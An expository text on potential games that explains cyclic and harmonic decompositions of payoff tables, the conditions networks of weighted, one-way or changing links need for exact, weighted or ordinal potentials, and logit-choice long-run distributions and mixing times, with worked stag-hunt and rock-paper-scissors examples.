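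Only the cyclic part prevents an exact potential. Adding the potentials of two games gives a potential for their sum, so we can check each part separately. No player can change the average or the neighbour's part by switching, so both have a constant potential. The own-strategy part has a potential equal to the sum of the two players' own parts. The coordination part always gives both players the same payoff, and that payoff is a potential. It can be negative for matching pairs, as it is for D against D, so the coordination part also includes games that reward choosing different strategies. These parts contribute zero to the condition for three strategies, while the cyclic part contributes six times its stake. In the example the total is 9, which is 6 × 1.5.

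Subtracting the cyclic part gives the closest game with an exact potential, but the result can be a different kind of game. Here a cooperator would earn 1.5 against a defector and another defector would earn only 1, so defecting would no longer be the better reply.

Szabó and Király measure the cyclic part's share of a payoff table by dividing the sum of its squared entries by the sum of the table's squared entries. In the example this gives 13.5/151, or about 9%. However, most of the 151 comes from the average and the neighbour's part, which don't affect how a player's own strategies compare. Without them the total is 28, and the cyclic share is about 48%.

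In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) obtain a similar split for any number of players. They connect strategy profiles that differ in one player's strategy, and the flow along each connection is the payoff change of the player who switches. Any such flow splits in exactly one way into a part equal to the change in some potential and a part that only circulates, which they call harmonic. For two players with the same payoff table, the harmonic part is the cyclic part. Their example is a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes. If the three wins are worth 1, 2 and 6, the harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the average stake, 3, and the rest has a potential.

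On a network, as *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) notes, the split works link by link, just as the loop test does.

### Removing a strategy

Any two strategies from a symmetric game form a symmetric two-strategy game, which always has a potential, even if the full game has none. Restricting rock-paper-scissors to two strategies therefore gives a potential, but it removes the cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, each lead around this cycle is 2, so the leads sum to 6 instead of the 0 that the condition requires.

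Every move in the loop that produces the 6 is profitable. Player 1 starts with rock and player 2 with scissors. Player 2 gains 2 by switching to paper, and player 1 then gains 2 by switching to scissors. Player 2 gains 1 by switching back to scissors, and player 1 gains 1 by returning to rock. Rock-paper-scissors, like matching pennies, therefore lacks even an ordinal potential.

If paper is removed, rock earns 0 against rock and 1 against scissors, while scissors earns −1 and 0. Rock is the better reply to both, and the game has a potential of 0 for two scissors players, 1 for a mixed pair and 2 for two rock players. Under best response, every player with at least one neighbour plays rock after one turn. The cycling that the model was meant to study disappears, and the predicted outcome depends on which strategy the modeller removed. Everyone ends on rock without paper, on scissors without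 rock, and on paper without scissors.

The reduced game has a potential even though rock against scissors is still zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) notes more generally that some zero-sum games have a potential, and that the true opposites of potential games are harmonic games.

Under best response, a strictly dominated strategy can be deleted without changing the set of equilibria. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against every possible choice of a neighbour. That other strategy then also earns more in total over all neighbours, so no player switches to the dominated one, and a player who starts on it leaves at its first turn. Deleting it may make another strategy dominated, which can then be deleted too.

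For example, suppose the stag hunters have a third option W, staying idle, which pays −1 whatever the neighbour does. Against an idle neighbour, hunting stag pays −0.6 and hunting hare pays 0, as they do against a hare hunter. With the strategies in the order C, D, W, the condition gives −0.5 instead of 0, so the full game has no exact potential. Best response still settles. Hunting hare always pays more than staying idle, so nobody is idle once everyone has had a turn, and from then on the players follow the potential of the ordinary stag hunt to an equilibrium. The idle hunters can still affect which equilibrium the players reach, because until they move they affect their neighbours' payoffs as hare hunters would.

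The same deletion can do harm under other update rules. Under logit choice, players still choose dominated strategies by mistake. If everyone has four neighbours and one strategy always earns 0.1 less per link than another, players choose the worse one 37% as often as the better one at K = 0.4. Their neighbours respond to those choices as they would to any others.

In the loner game, a cooperator never earns more than a defector against the same opponent, and the two earn the same only against loners. A best-response player who keeps its strategy when indifferent will therefore never switch to cooperation, and deleting cooperation leaves a two-strategy game between defectors and loners. But imitators compare their payoffs with a neighbour's, so they can still switch to cooperation. On a square lattice with four neighbours each, two adjacent cooperators among loners earn 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 each,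 while a loner earns 8, so loners next to them tend to copy them. Defectors then do well among the cooperators, and once defectors mostly meet each other, loners earn more than they do. *Fourier decomposition of payoff matrix for symmetric three-strategy games* (Szabó, Bodó and colleagues, 2014) shows that the cyclic part of this kind of game is proportional to the difference between what a defector and a cooperator earn when they meet, so it is never zero in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper also reports that earlier studies of the game found oscillations in mixed populations and rotating spirals of strategies in spatial ones.

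Sometimes the third strategy is the subject of the study. Removing the individual solution from the cooperation game described earlier leaves an ordinary two-strategy game with a potential, but that game can't show whether individual solutions make cooperation rarer. Nor does defection dominate the individual solution, which would justify removing it. Against a defector, the individual solution yields b − c_I, which is positive, while defection yields zero.

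### Players with different payoff tables

The two-strategy result assumes that both players have the same payoff table. It can fail if, for example, the stag is worth 2 to the second hunter but still 1 to the first, and the other payoffs stay the same. When the neighbour changes from D to C, the first hunter's gain from playing C instead of D rises from −0.6 to 0.5, an increase of 1.1. The second hunter's gain rises from −0.6 to 1.5, an increase of 2.1. The sum around the loop is the difference between these increases, 1.0, so the game has no exact potential.

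This game has no exact potential because it is the sum of a game that has one and a matching-pennies game. The stake in the matching-pennies game is one eighth of the loop sum, here 0.125. The second hunter collects this amount from the first when they match and pays it to the first when they differ. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this holds generally. When the players have different payoff tables, the part that blocks a potential consists entirely of matching-pennies games on pairs of strategies. In symmetric games, it consists of rock-paper-scissors games on triples, and rock-paper-scissors is a combination of two matching-pennies games.

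A game must also meet more conditions to have a potential when the two players have different payoff tables. Liu and Zhu derive a minimum of (n − 1)² conditions when each player has n strategies. That means one condition for two strategies, compared with none when the players share a table, four instead of one for three strategies, and 81 instead of 36 for ten.

The two hunters still have a weighted potential, with weights of 21 for the first and 11 for the second, because 21 × 1.1 = 11 × 2.1. No positive weights can balance the loop if one player gains more from C when the opponent plays C and the other player gains less. Szabó and Borsos list relationships that can work this way, including buyers and sellers, property owners and criminals, and conformists and rebels. In such games, if neither player has a strategy that is always better, the players keep switching strategies in a cycle,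 as in matching pennies.

### When a small cyclic part leaves an ordinal potential

The small side bet left the stag hunters with an ordinal potential because it reversed no profitable switch. A small rock-paper-scissors part can also preserve an ordinal potential. Against any one opponent strategy, rock-paper-scissors with stake s pays +s, 0 and −s for the three replies, so it shifts the comparison between two replies by at most 2s. Suppose three strategies pay 3, 2 and 1 regardless of the opponent. Any two differ by at least 1, so a stake below 0.5 reverses no comparison, and the old potential still rises with every profitable switch. A larger cyclic part can reverse some comparisons, and the players may then cycle.

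This argument requires that the original game has no ties. Consider a game in which two players earn 1 if they choose the same of three strategies and 0 otherwise. A player whose opponent is on strategy 2 is indifferent between strategies 1 and 3. If we add rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.01, the player gains 0.02 by switching from one of these to the other. Two players on different strategies can then cycle through all six mismatched profiles, with the player who switches gaining 0.02 at each step, so the game has no ordinal potential. The same is true for any smaller positive stake. Players who choose best responses avoid this cycle because matching the opponent gives a payoff of about 1, but players who accept any improvement may follow it indefinitely.

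On a network, the cyclic part must be smaller for the old potential to keep rising with every profitable switch. On a single link the stag hunters could bet anything below 0.25, but on the path of three players the bet must stay below 0.025. The middle hunter prefers D by only 0.1 when one neighbour plays C and the other D. Suppose it bets 0.1 with each neighbour, winning against the C player when they match and against the D player when they differ. The bets add 0.4 to its gain from playing C instead of D, so it now prefers C, and the old potential falls when it switches.

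## Which networks preserve the potential

The sum of the pair potentials is a potential on a network of any shape, provided that links run both ways, both players on a link give it equal weight, and each player's payoff is the sum of what they earn across their links.

### Links that count more for one player

Suppose player i weights its payoff against player j by wᵢⱼ, and j weights its payoff against i by wⱼᵢ. The weights may differ, as when a small supplier depends heavily on a large customer that hardly depends on the supplier. In the stag hunt, a neighbour's move from D to C then raises the gain from playing C by 1.1wᵢⱼ for i and by 1.1wⱼᵢ for j. The sum around the four-step loop is the difference between these two increases, so the game has an exact potential only if wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ on every link. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, prove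 this for two-strategy games in which players may want to match some neighbours and differ from others. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, prove it for a version of the stag hunt.

Unequal weights may still leave a weighted potential. Write λᵢ for the fixed positive number that multiplies player i's payoff changes, since w now stands for the links. The loop test then compares 1.1λᵢwᵢⱼ with 1.1λⱼwⱼᵢ, so the numbers must satisfy

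λᵢwᵢⱼ = λⱼwⱼᵢ on every link.

If they do, both sides give the same value for the link, and the potential is the sum of the pair potentials, each multiplied by its link's value. When player i switches strategy, the term for each of its links changes by λᵢ times i's gain on that link, so the potential changes by λᵢ times i's total gain. This works for any symmetric game with any number of strategies, provided it has an exact potential.

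To find the numbers, set λ = 1 for any one player and walk along the links, using λⱼ = λᵢwᵢⱼ/wⱼᵢ at each step. A conflict can arise only when the walk comes back to a player who already has a number. Take a triangle with these weights:

| Link | Weight for the first player | Weight for the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 6 |

Starting from λ₁ = 1, the walk gives λ₂ = 2 and λ₃ = 6. The last link then requires 6 × 1 = 1 × 6, which is true. If player 1 gave that link a weight of 5 instead of 6, no set of λ values would satisfy the condition on every link.

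In general, the numbers exist if and only if all links run both ways and the product of the weights around every cycle is the same in both directions. In the triangle, the products are 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 one way and 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 the other. The condition is necessary because, when the equations λᵢwᵢⱼ = λⱼwⱼᵢ are multiplied around a cycle, every λ appears once on each side and cancels. It is sufficient because any two routes to a player then give that player the same number.

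*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) derives this condition for players who choose how much of a shared good to produce. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives it for self-driving vehicles that try to keep clear of one another. Both papers relate it to Kolmogorov's criterion for reversible random processes, which look the same when run backwards.

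A network with no cycles always meets the condition, as long as its links run both ways. For other networks, *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) shows that it is enough to check one cycle for each link outside a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the players without closing a cycle. A connected network with n players and m links therefore needs m − n + 1 checks, or 10,001 for the square lattice with 10,000 players. If every player is linked to every other, the number is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, the same as the number of conditions on a payoff table with n strategies. The counts match because the logarithm of wᵢⱼ/wⱼᵢ must equal the difference between the logarithms of two λs, just as one strategy's lead over another had to equal the difference between two scores.

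The condition also always holds when wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ differ only because of traits of the individual players, not of particular pairs. Hu and colleagues give the case wᵢⱼ = γᵢτⱼ, where γᵢ measures how sensitive player i is to others and τⱼ how much influence player j has. Setting λᵢ = τᵢ/γᵢ makes both sides of the equation equal τᵢτⱼ.

### Averaging payoffs

If a player with d neighbours averages its payoffs instead of adding them, it gives each link a weight of 1/d. Setting each player's λ to its degree then makes both sides of the equation 1 on every link, so the unchanged sum of the pair potentials is a weighted potential for the averaged game. On the path of three stag hunters, for example, when player 2 switches, taking the profile from CDC to CCC, the potential still rises by 1 but player 2's payoff rises by only 0.5.

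When all players have the same degree, the weights λ are all equal, and dividing the potential by that degree makes it exact. On irregular networks, averaging payoffs usually leaves only a weighted potential, and under logit choice the averaging makes well-connected players err more often.

The same reasoning covers links of different strengths. *Social Network Analysis Using Coordination Games* (Arava, 2018) looks for communities in social networks by letting each player choose a community. A player earns the strength of its links to neighbours in the same community, divided by the total strength of all its links. That total is the player's λ, and the potential is the combined strength of all links within communities.

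### One-way links

On a one-way link, player i responds to player j but j does not respond to i, so wᵢⱼ is positive and wⱼᵢ is zero. No positive λs can satisfy the equation, and the game has no weighted potential.

Vanelli and colleagues show that a network of players who all want to differ may have no pure equilibrium. In their example, three players form a one-way ring in which player 2 watches player 1, player 3 watches player 2, and player 1 watches player 3. Each chooses A or B and earns 1 if it differs from the player it watches. A pure equilibrium would need three changes of strategy around the ring, but with two strategies the number of changes must be even.

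The players therefore never stop switching. Suppose they start from AAB, which lists the strategies of players 1, 2 and 3 in order. Player 2 matches player 1, so it switches to B. Player 3 then matches player 2 and wants to switch. At every point exactly one player is dissatisfied, and its switch makes the next player dissatisfied. The profiles run AAB, ABB, ABA, BBA, BAA, BAB and back to AAB, and each of the six switches raises the switching player's payoff by 1. As in matching pennies, such a loop rules out even an ordinal potential.

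If the links run both ways, so that each player wants to differ from both others, the game is local max-cut with equal weights, and its exact potential is the number of links whose ends differ. From AAA, the first player to switch raises the potential from 0 to 2, after which nobody can gain by switching. In *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013) prove that on any undirected network, with any number of strategies, such players settle after at most as many switches as there are links. They also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard on networks with one-way links.

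The triangle can fail even when the links run both ways. Suppose each player gives a weight of 1.01 to the player it watched on the ring and 1 to the other. When its two neighbours play alike, it chooses the opposite, and when they differ, it opposes the one with the larger weight. In both cases it does what it did on the one-way ring, so the players again switch forever. The small difference matters because every equilibrium of the balanced triangle contains two indifferent players, and the extra 0.01 gives one of them a reason to switch.

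Players who choose amounts can be less sensitive to one-way links. In an example by Bayer and colleagues, three players on a one-way ring each want a total of 1 from their own production and that of the player before them. The only equilibrium is for each to produce 0.5. If one player starts at 1 and the others at 0, each only ever produces 0 or 1, and production moves around the ring forever. But if players benefit even slightly less from their neighbour's production than from their own, best response converges to the equilibrium. With two strategies and no private preference, weakening the links like this has no effect, because a player's choice depends only on which strategy gives the higher payoff.

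### What one-way links leave intact

The stag hunt on a one-way ring still has equilibria, including everyone playing C and everyone playing D. Vanelli and colleagues show more generally that when all players want to match those they watch, some sequence of best responses leads from any profile to an equilibrium. In one such sequence, D players who would gain from C switch until none are left, and then C players who would gain from D do the same. The second round only makes C less attractive, so nobody playing D wants to switch to C, and the process ends after at most 2n switches. If players revise in random order, such a sequence will eventually occur.

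When the three hunters on the ring start from CCD, however, the outcome depends on the order in which they revise. If they revise in the order 1, 2, 3, everyone is on D after two switches. If they revise in the order 1, 3, 2, the profiles run CCD, DCD, DCC, DDC, CDC, CDD and back to CCD, and every switch is profitable. If the game had a potential, no order of revision could produce such a cycle.

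Players can all choose the same strategy only if their strategy sets have one in common. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016) studies games in which players earn more by matching but have different strategy sets. These games may have no pure equilibrium when the network is directed, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) notes that they always have one when the network is undirected.

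One-way links don't cause this problem if they never form a loop. We can then number the players so that each player's best strategy depends only on players with lower numbers. Player 1's best strategy never changes, so player 1 settles on it at the first turn. Player 2 can then settle, and so on. Bayer and colleagues prove convergence for networks of this kind in their setting, and give the example of cities along a river, where each city's pollution affects only the cities downstream.

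With finitely many strategies, these networks also have an ordinal potential. One is a weighted sum of all the players' payoffs, with the largest weight on player 1 and each later player's weight much smaller than the one before. If the weights fall steeply enough, a profitable switch raises the player's own term by more than it can lower the terms of later players, so the sum rises.

### Different games on different links

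When the game on each link has an exact potential, the sum of these potentials is an exact potential for the whole network, even if every link has a different game. Szabó and Borsos write the sum in this general form. For example, a player can play a stag hunt with one neighbour and a snowdrift game with another, using the same strategy in both, and the network still has an exact potential because each game has one.

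The two players on a link may have different roles. In the Battle of the Sexes, both want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose the first player earns 2 and the second 1 if they meet at the first place, the reverse if they meet at the second, and neither earns anything if they miss each other. For either player, the gain from choosing the first place over the second rises by 3 when the other player switches to the first, so the game passes the loop test. Qi, Cheng and Dong (2014), in *On Networked Evolutionary Games*, draw arrows on the links of such networks to show which player has which role. The arrows do not mean that influence runs only one way.

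Weighted potentials add up only if each player can use the same λ on all its links. The two hunters who valued the stag at 1 and 2 had a weighted potential with weights of 21 and 11. On an undirected network of such hunters, each can keep its own weight whoever its neighbours are, so a weighted potential exists. If three hunters form a triangle, and each values a stag at 2 when hunting with the next player clockwise and at 1 with the other, every link still has a weighted potential. The whole game has none, because the product around the triangle is 2.1³ (about 9.3) in one direction and 1.1³ (about 1.3) in the other.

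As in matching pennies, no weights at all fit a link between a player who wants to match and one who wants to differ.

### Groups of more than two

A public goods game involves a whole group at once. Each member can contribute at a private cost c, and every member receives a benefit b(n) when n members contribute. The potential is b(n) − cn. If a player joins n − 1 contributors, its payoff changes by b(n) − b(n − 1) − c, and the potential changes by the same amount.

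In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026), players belong to several groups and play one game in each. If each player uses the same strategy in all its groups, the sum of the group potentials is an exact potential for the whole population, by the same argument as for links.

The potential counts the common benefit once, while the group's total payoff counts it once for each member. Suppose a group has four members, a contribution costs 1, and each contribution gives every member 0.5. With n contributors, the potential is −0.5n, so best response leads to no contributions, although each contribution would give the group a total benefit of 2. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) gives the general threshold for this linear game. An individual gains by contributing only if the total benefit of a contribution is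 greater than its cost times the group size.

If the same four players instead each receive the whole benefit of 3 as soon as two of them contribute, the potential for zero to four contributors is 0, −1, 1, 0 and −1. The game then has two kinds of pure equilibrium, one with no contributors and one with exactly two.

The formula extends beyond common benefits to any two-strategy group game in which a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others contribute. Let g(k) be the gain from contributing when k others do. With n contributors, the sum g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n − 1) is an exact potential, because it rises by g(k) when a player joins k contributors. In a snowdrift game where contributors split the cost C of a task that gives everyone B, this potential is B − C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The general formula is the group version of the result that symmetric two-strategy games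 always have a potential.

### Networked potential games in control theory

*Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* defines a networked potential game as a networked evolutionary game whose two-player game has an exact potential.

In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma on a ring of four players, described earlier, the pair potential is −2 for two cooperators, 0 for a mixed pair and 1 for two defectors. This gives the following totals, including those between the two uniform profiles:

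| Defectors on the ring | Potential |
|---|---|
| None | −8 |
| One | −4 |
| Two, side by side | −1 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 0 |
| Three | 2 |
| Four | 4 |

Two defectors on opposite sides have a higher potential than two side by side because the second one to defect gains 4 against two cooperators, but only 3 against a cooperator and a defector. (The paper's printed list of 16 values has these two cases the wrong way round for four profiles, because it numbers the players around the ring differently from the formula.)

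Such examples are found by solving a system of linear equations, the potential equation, which has a solution exactly when the game has an exact potential. For 30 players with two strategies each, the system has about 16 billion unknowns. To show that a networked game has a potential, it is enough to solve the system for a single link, which has four unknowns.

In a game with a weighted potential, the players' weights may also be unknown. Cheng and Ji (2021), in *Weighted and Near Weighted Potential Games with Application to Game Theoretic Control*, find them by repeatedly fitting a potential to the current weights and then fitting new weights to that potential. Their example, a game between one player with two strategies and another with three, takes 214 rounds. On a network with known link weights, the walk along the links gives the players' weights directly.

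A potential helps only if players respond to the payoffs it describes. Qi and colleagues also model players who play with all their neighbours but can see only some of them. If each player in the undirected triangle of players who want to differ sees only the player it watched on the one-way ring, the game still has an exact potential, but the players behave as they did on the ring and switch forever. With each switch, a player gains 1 on the visible link and loses 1 on the hidden one, so the potential stays at 2.

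### Networks that change

If links appear and disappear, the potential can change without anyone switching. Suppose a stag hunter has a single link, which alternates between a triangle of C players and a triangle of D players. The triangles' members never switch, as in the earlier example of two triangles, but the hunter switches after every move of the link. While the hunter plays C with the C triangle, the link contributes −0.1 to the potential. When the link moves to the D triangle, its contribution drops to −0.6, and the hunter's switch to D raises it to 0. When the link moves back, the contribution drops to −0.6 again, and the hunter's switch to C raises it to −0.1. Every move of the link lowers the potential, so the process never ends. If the network stops changing, the usual guarantee applies from then on.

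*Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* handles changing networks with a state-based potential, which depends on both the current network and the players' strategies. The potential must change by exactly the player's gain when a player switches strategy, and it must not fall when the network changes. Then players who switch to better strategies, but sometimes keep their old one out of inertia, end up at a profile where nobody can gain by switching, even if the network changes again. The example of the hunter with the alternating link violates the second condition.

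When players choose their own links, each link is part of a player's strategy, so the network takes the place of the strategy profile. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) studies noisy link choices and proves that a potential exists if and only if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run every change of a link happens as often as its reverse.

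The table lists the kind of potential that remains under each assumption. Each game has an exact potential on a single link before any weights apply, except in the row on groups.

| Feature of the network | Potential that survives |
|---|---|
| Two-way links, summed payoffs, any shape | Exact |
| Different games on different links | Exact |
| Link weights equal in both directions | Exact |
| Payoffs averaged over neighbours | Exact if all degrees are equal, otherwise generally weighted |
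| Unequal two-way weights, with equal products around every cycle | Weighted |
| Unequal two-way weights, with unequal products around some cycle | No weighted potential, and players who want to differ may never settle |
| One-way links without loops | Ordinal |
| One-way links with loops | No weighted potential, and often no ordinal one |
| Groups with two strategies, where only the number of contributors matters | Exact |
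| Links that change from outside | State-based, if no change of links lowers it |

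## Choice with errors: the long-run distribution and the time to reach it

Best response settles in a potential game, but under logit choice players keep making errors, so the question becomes what share of the time the population spends in each profile in the long run. Lawrence Blume answered it in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). If the game has an exact potential U, and one randomly chosen player at a time revises by logit choice, the long-run probability of a profile s is

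p(s) = exp(U(s)/K) / Z,

where K is the noise level and Z is the sum of exp(U/K) over all profiles, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. Comparing two profiles doesn't require Z, because it cancels.

### Deriving the formula

Take two profiles s and t that differ only in the strategy of player i. To go from s to t, player i must get the turn, which has probability 1/n, and then choose its strategy in t. The logit probability of that choice is exp(uᵢ(t)/K) divided by the sum of such terms over all of i's strategies. For the move from t back to s, the numerator is exp(uᵢ(s)/K) and the denominator is the same, because the neighbours have not moved. The move from s to t is therefore exp((uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s))/K) times as likely as the reverse. With an exact potential, this factor equals exp((U(t) − U(s))/K), which is p(t)/p(s). Hence

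p(s) × (probability of moving from s to t) = p(t) × (probability of moving from t to s).

This condition is called detailed balance. If the population's profile is distributed according to p, every move happens as often as its reverse, so the distribution doesn't change. No other distribution can persist, because errors allow the population to get from any profile to any other, and the distribution approaches p from every starting point.

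This argument depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a move and its reverse, so other rules with the same ratio lead to the same distribution. Szabó and Borsos describe one such rule, the Metropolis rule. A player considers a random alternative, always adopts it if its payoff is at least as high, and otherwise adopts it with probability exp(−loss/K). The long-run probabilities also stay the same if some players revise more often than others.

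### The stag hunt on a triangle

Three stag hunters all linked to one another have eight profiles. The potential is the sum of the pair potentials, which are 0 for two D players, −0.6 for a mixed pair and −0.1 for two C players.

| Players on C | Profiles | Potential of each | Total probability at K = 0.5 | Total probability at K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.953 |
| One | 3 | −1.2 | 0.133 | under 0.0001 |
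| Two | 3 | −1.3 | 0.109 | under 0.0001 |
| Three | 1 | −0.3 | 0.269 | 0.047 |

Detailed balance is easy to check here. At K = 0.5 the population is at all-D 48.9% of the time. Player 1 gets a third of the turns and, at all-D, switches to C by mistake with probability 0.083, so this move happens on about 1.4% of all turns. The population is at the profile where only player 1 plays C 4.4% of the time. There, player 1 returns to D with probability 0.917 when it gets the turn, so the reverse move also happens on about 1.4% of all turns.

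As K falls and errors become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the profile with the highest potential. This is the uniform profile in which everybody earns less, although best response without errors could have stopped at either uniform profile.

Errors are more likely when they lose less payoff. A hunter loses less by leaving all-C than by leaving all-D, so the population leaves all-C more easily. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the strategy that is harder to leave risk dominant, meaning that it pays more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Here that strategy is D, which would earn (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, while C would earn (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. In every symmetric two-strategy game with two uniform equilibria, the risk-dominant strategy's uniform profile has the higher potential, so when errors are rare, the population plays that strategy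 almost all the time in the long run.

### Large populations

On a network with m links, all-D is exp(0.1m/K) times as probable as all-C, because the two potentials differ by 0.1 per link. Adding links therefore makes all-C rarer relative to all-D, but a large population doesn't necessarily spend most of its time on all-D.

On a ring, Z can be calculated exactly by multiplying a two-by-two table along the links. With 30 stag hunters on a ring, all-D has a probability of 99.97% at K = 0.1. At K = 0.5 its probability is only 0.2%, though it is still about 400 times as probable as all-C. The population is then nearly always in one of the billion mixed profiles, each less probable than all-D, and on average 64% of the players are on D. Szabó and Borsos describe this trade-off with a formula from physics, in which the population settles near the maximum of the average potential plus K times the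 entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the profiles. The potential dominates at small K, but as K grows the number of profiles matters more, until it dominates instead.

### The same model in magnetism

The logit stag hunt is mathematically the same as the Ising model, which physicists devised a century ago to explain why iron becomes magnetic. Each atom has a spin of +1 or −1, neighbouring spins tend to align, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. Let σ be +1 for a D player and −1 for a C player. The pair potential of the stag hunt is then

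0.275σσ′ + 0.025(σ + σ′) − 0.325,

which gives the same three values as before. The first term is the pull towards alignment, and the second is a weak field towards D, which grows with a player's number of neighbours. The constant has no effect. The potential is the magnet's energy with the sign reversed, K is its temperature, and logit choice is the rule physicists call Glauber dynamics. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, write the general coordination game in this form. Their measure h of the field's relative strength is the difference between the losses from leaving the two equilibria, divided by their sum. In the stag hunt it is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 + 0.5) = 1/11.

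Known results on magnets therefore carry over. Suppose that the loss from hunting stag alone is 0.5 instead of 0.6, so that neither strategy is risk dominant and the field is zero. Onsager's exact solution of the Ising model then implies that a very large square lattice has a critical noise level, at K ≈ 0.57. Above this level the two strategies have equal shares, and below it one of them keeps a majority, although the payoffs favour neither. A ring has no such threshold. A boundary between a stretch of C players and a stretch of D players lowers the potential by the same amount wherever it lies, so at any positive noise level a long ring breaks up into stretches of both.

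### Averaged payoffs

If players average their payoffs over their neighbours instead of adding them up, the stag hunt has only a weighted potential on most irregular networks. A weighted potential is enough for best response to settle, but not for Blume's formula to hold.

Suppose two linked players i and j, with dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours, go round the four-step loop from the test for a potential, with i moving first. Detailed balance requires the product of the four switching probabilities to be the same in both directions. Each switch is exp(gain/K) times as likely as its reverse, where the gain is the mover's own, so the four gains must add up to zero. When j moves to C, i's gain from playing C rises by 1.1/dᵢ. When i moves to C, j's gain rises by 1.1/dⱼ. The sum round the loop is 1.1/dⱼ − 1.1/dᵢ, which is zero only if the two players have the same degree. Detailed balance can therefore hold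 on a connected network only if all players have the same degree, which makes the network regular. The same is true of every symmetric two-strategy game in which a player's gain from switching depends on what its neighbours do.

On a regular network of degree d, averaging payoffs instead of summing them amounts to multiplying K by d, so the long-run probabilities are proportional to exp(U/(dK)). An irregular network still has a unique long-run distribution, but no such formula gives it. For the path of three stag hunters with averaged payoffs and K = 0.5, solving the eight equations for the long-run probabilities gives all-D a probability of 0.287, while the formula with summed payoffs gives 0.339. No single value of K corrects the formula, because the right ratio between all-D and the profile where only an end player is on C requires K = 0.59, while the right ratio between all-D and the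 profile where only the middle player is on C requires K = 0.71.

Each player's moves out of all-D and back to it no longer balance either. The middle player takes the population out of all-D in 2.2% of all turns but returns it in only 1.4%, while the two end players together take it out in 4.4% and return it in 5.3%. The middle player's payoff differences are half as large as with summed payoffs, so it errs more often. It therefore tends to start the moves towards C, and the end players more often complete the return to D.

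### Other weighted potentials

A weighted potential can even be highest at an equilibrium where the population spends little of its time. Suppose two linked players both want to match. Player 1 loses 0.6 by leaving CC alone and 0.4 by leaving DD alone, while player 2 loses 2 and 8. With weights of 10 and 1, the game has a weighted potential, which is 0 at DD and −2 at CC. Under logit choice with little noise, however, player 2 hardly ever errs, so nearly every switch between equilibria starts with an error by player 1. Player 1 loses less by leaving DD than by leaving CC, so the population is more likely to leave DD. At K = 0.05 it spends about 98% of its time at CC, which has the lower potential.

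The formula would hold again if each player had its own noise level, inversely proportional to its weight. Player 2's K would then be ten times player 1's. With averaged payoffs, a player with many neighbours would need a smaller K to cancel the effect of the averaging.

### Simultaneous revision

Blume's formula also assumes that players revise one at a time. If they all revise at once, the long-run probability of a profile is instead proportional to a product with one factor per player, at least for a symmetric game with an exact potential on a network with two-way links. A player's factor is the sum of exp(V/K) over the strategies it could choose next, where V is the sum of the pair potentials between that strategy and its neighbours' current ones. Detailed balance holds because swapping the current and next profiles does not change the total of the pair potentials between the players'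 next strategies and their neighbours' current ones.

Two linked stag hunters who update simultaneously at K = 0.1 are on different strategies 39% of the time, compared with 0.4% if they take turns. Under simultaneous best response without errors, two hunters who start on different strategies swap forever. With errors they can stop swapping, but only when one of them makes an error.

All-D is still selected in this example as K approaches zero, but in some other games no profile is selected. If two linked players each earn 1 for differing from the other and 0 for matching, the sums are the same for every profile, so all four profiles have probability 1/4 at every noise level. The players therefore match half the time. If they revise in turn instead, they rarely match when K is small.

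### How far the potential has to fall

The formula gives the long-run distribution, but reaching it may take too long for it to matter. On the triangle, a population that starts on all-C takes about 30 turns on average to reach all-D at K = 0.5 and about 45,000 at K = 0.1. To reach all-D, it must pass through a profile with two cooperators, where the potential is 1.0 lower than on all-C. At low noise, the chance of an error that lowers the potential by 1.0 is about exp(−1.0/K).

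Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove that this reasoning works in any game with an exact potential. They study the mixing time, which is the number of turns after which the population's probabilities are close to the long-run ones from any starting profile. "Close" means that the absolute differences, summed over all profiles, come to at most one half. For n players with k strategies each, the mixing time is at most

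2kn × exp(R/K) × (R/K + n ln k + ln 4),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential. For the triangle at K = 0.1 this gives about 87 million turns, which is far too pessimistic.

A sharper result holds as K approaches zero. Auletta and colleagues prove, with upper and lower bounds, that the mixing time then grows like exp(barrier/K). The barrier is defined over pairs of profiles in which the second has at least as high a potential as the first. For each pair, take the smallest fall in potential below its starting value that any route from the first profile to the second allows. The barrier is the largest of these falls over all pairs. On the triangle it is 1.0.

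They also prove that if K is larger than n times the biggest change in the potential that one switch can make, mixing takes on the order of n log n turns, which is about as fast as possible. For 30 stag hunters on a ring, K would have to be more than 36. At that level the players choose almost at random, so this result has little to do with equilibrium.

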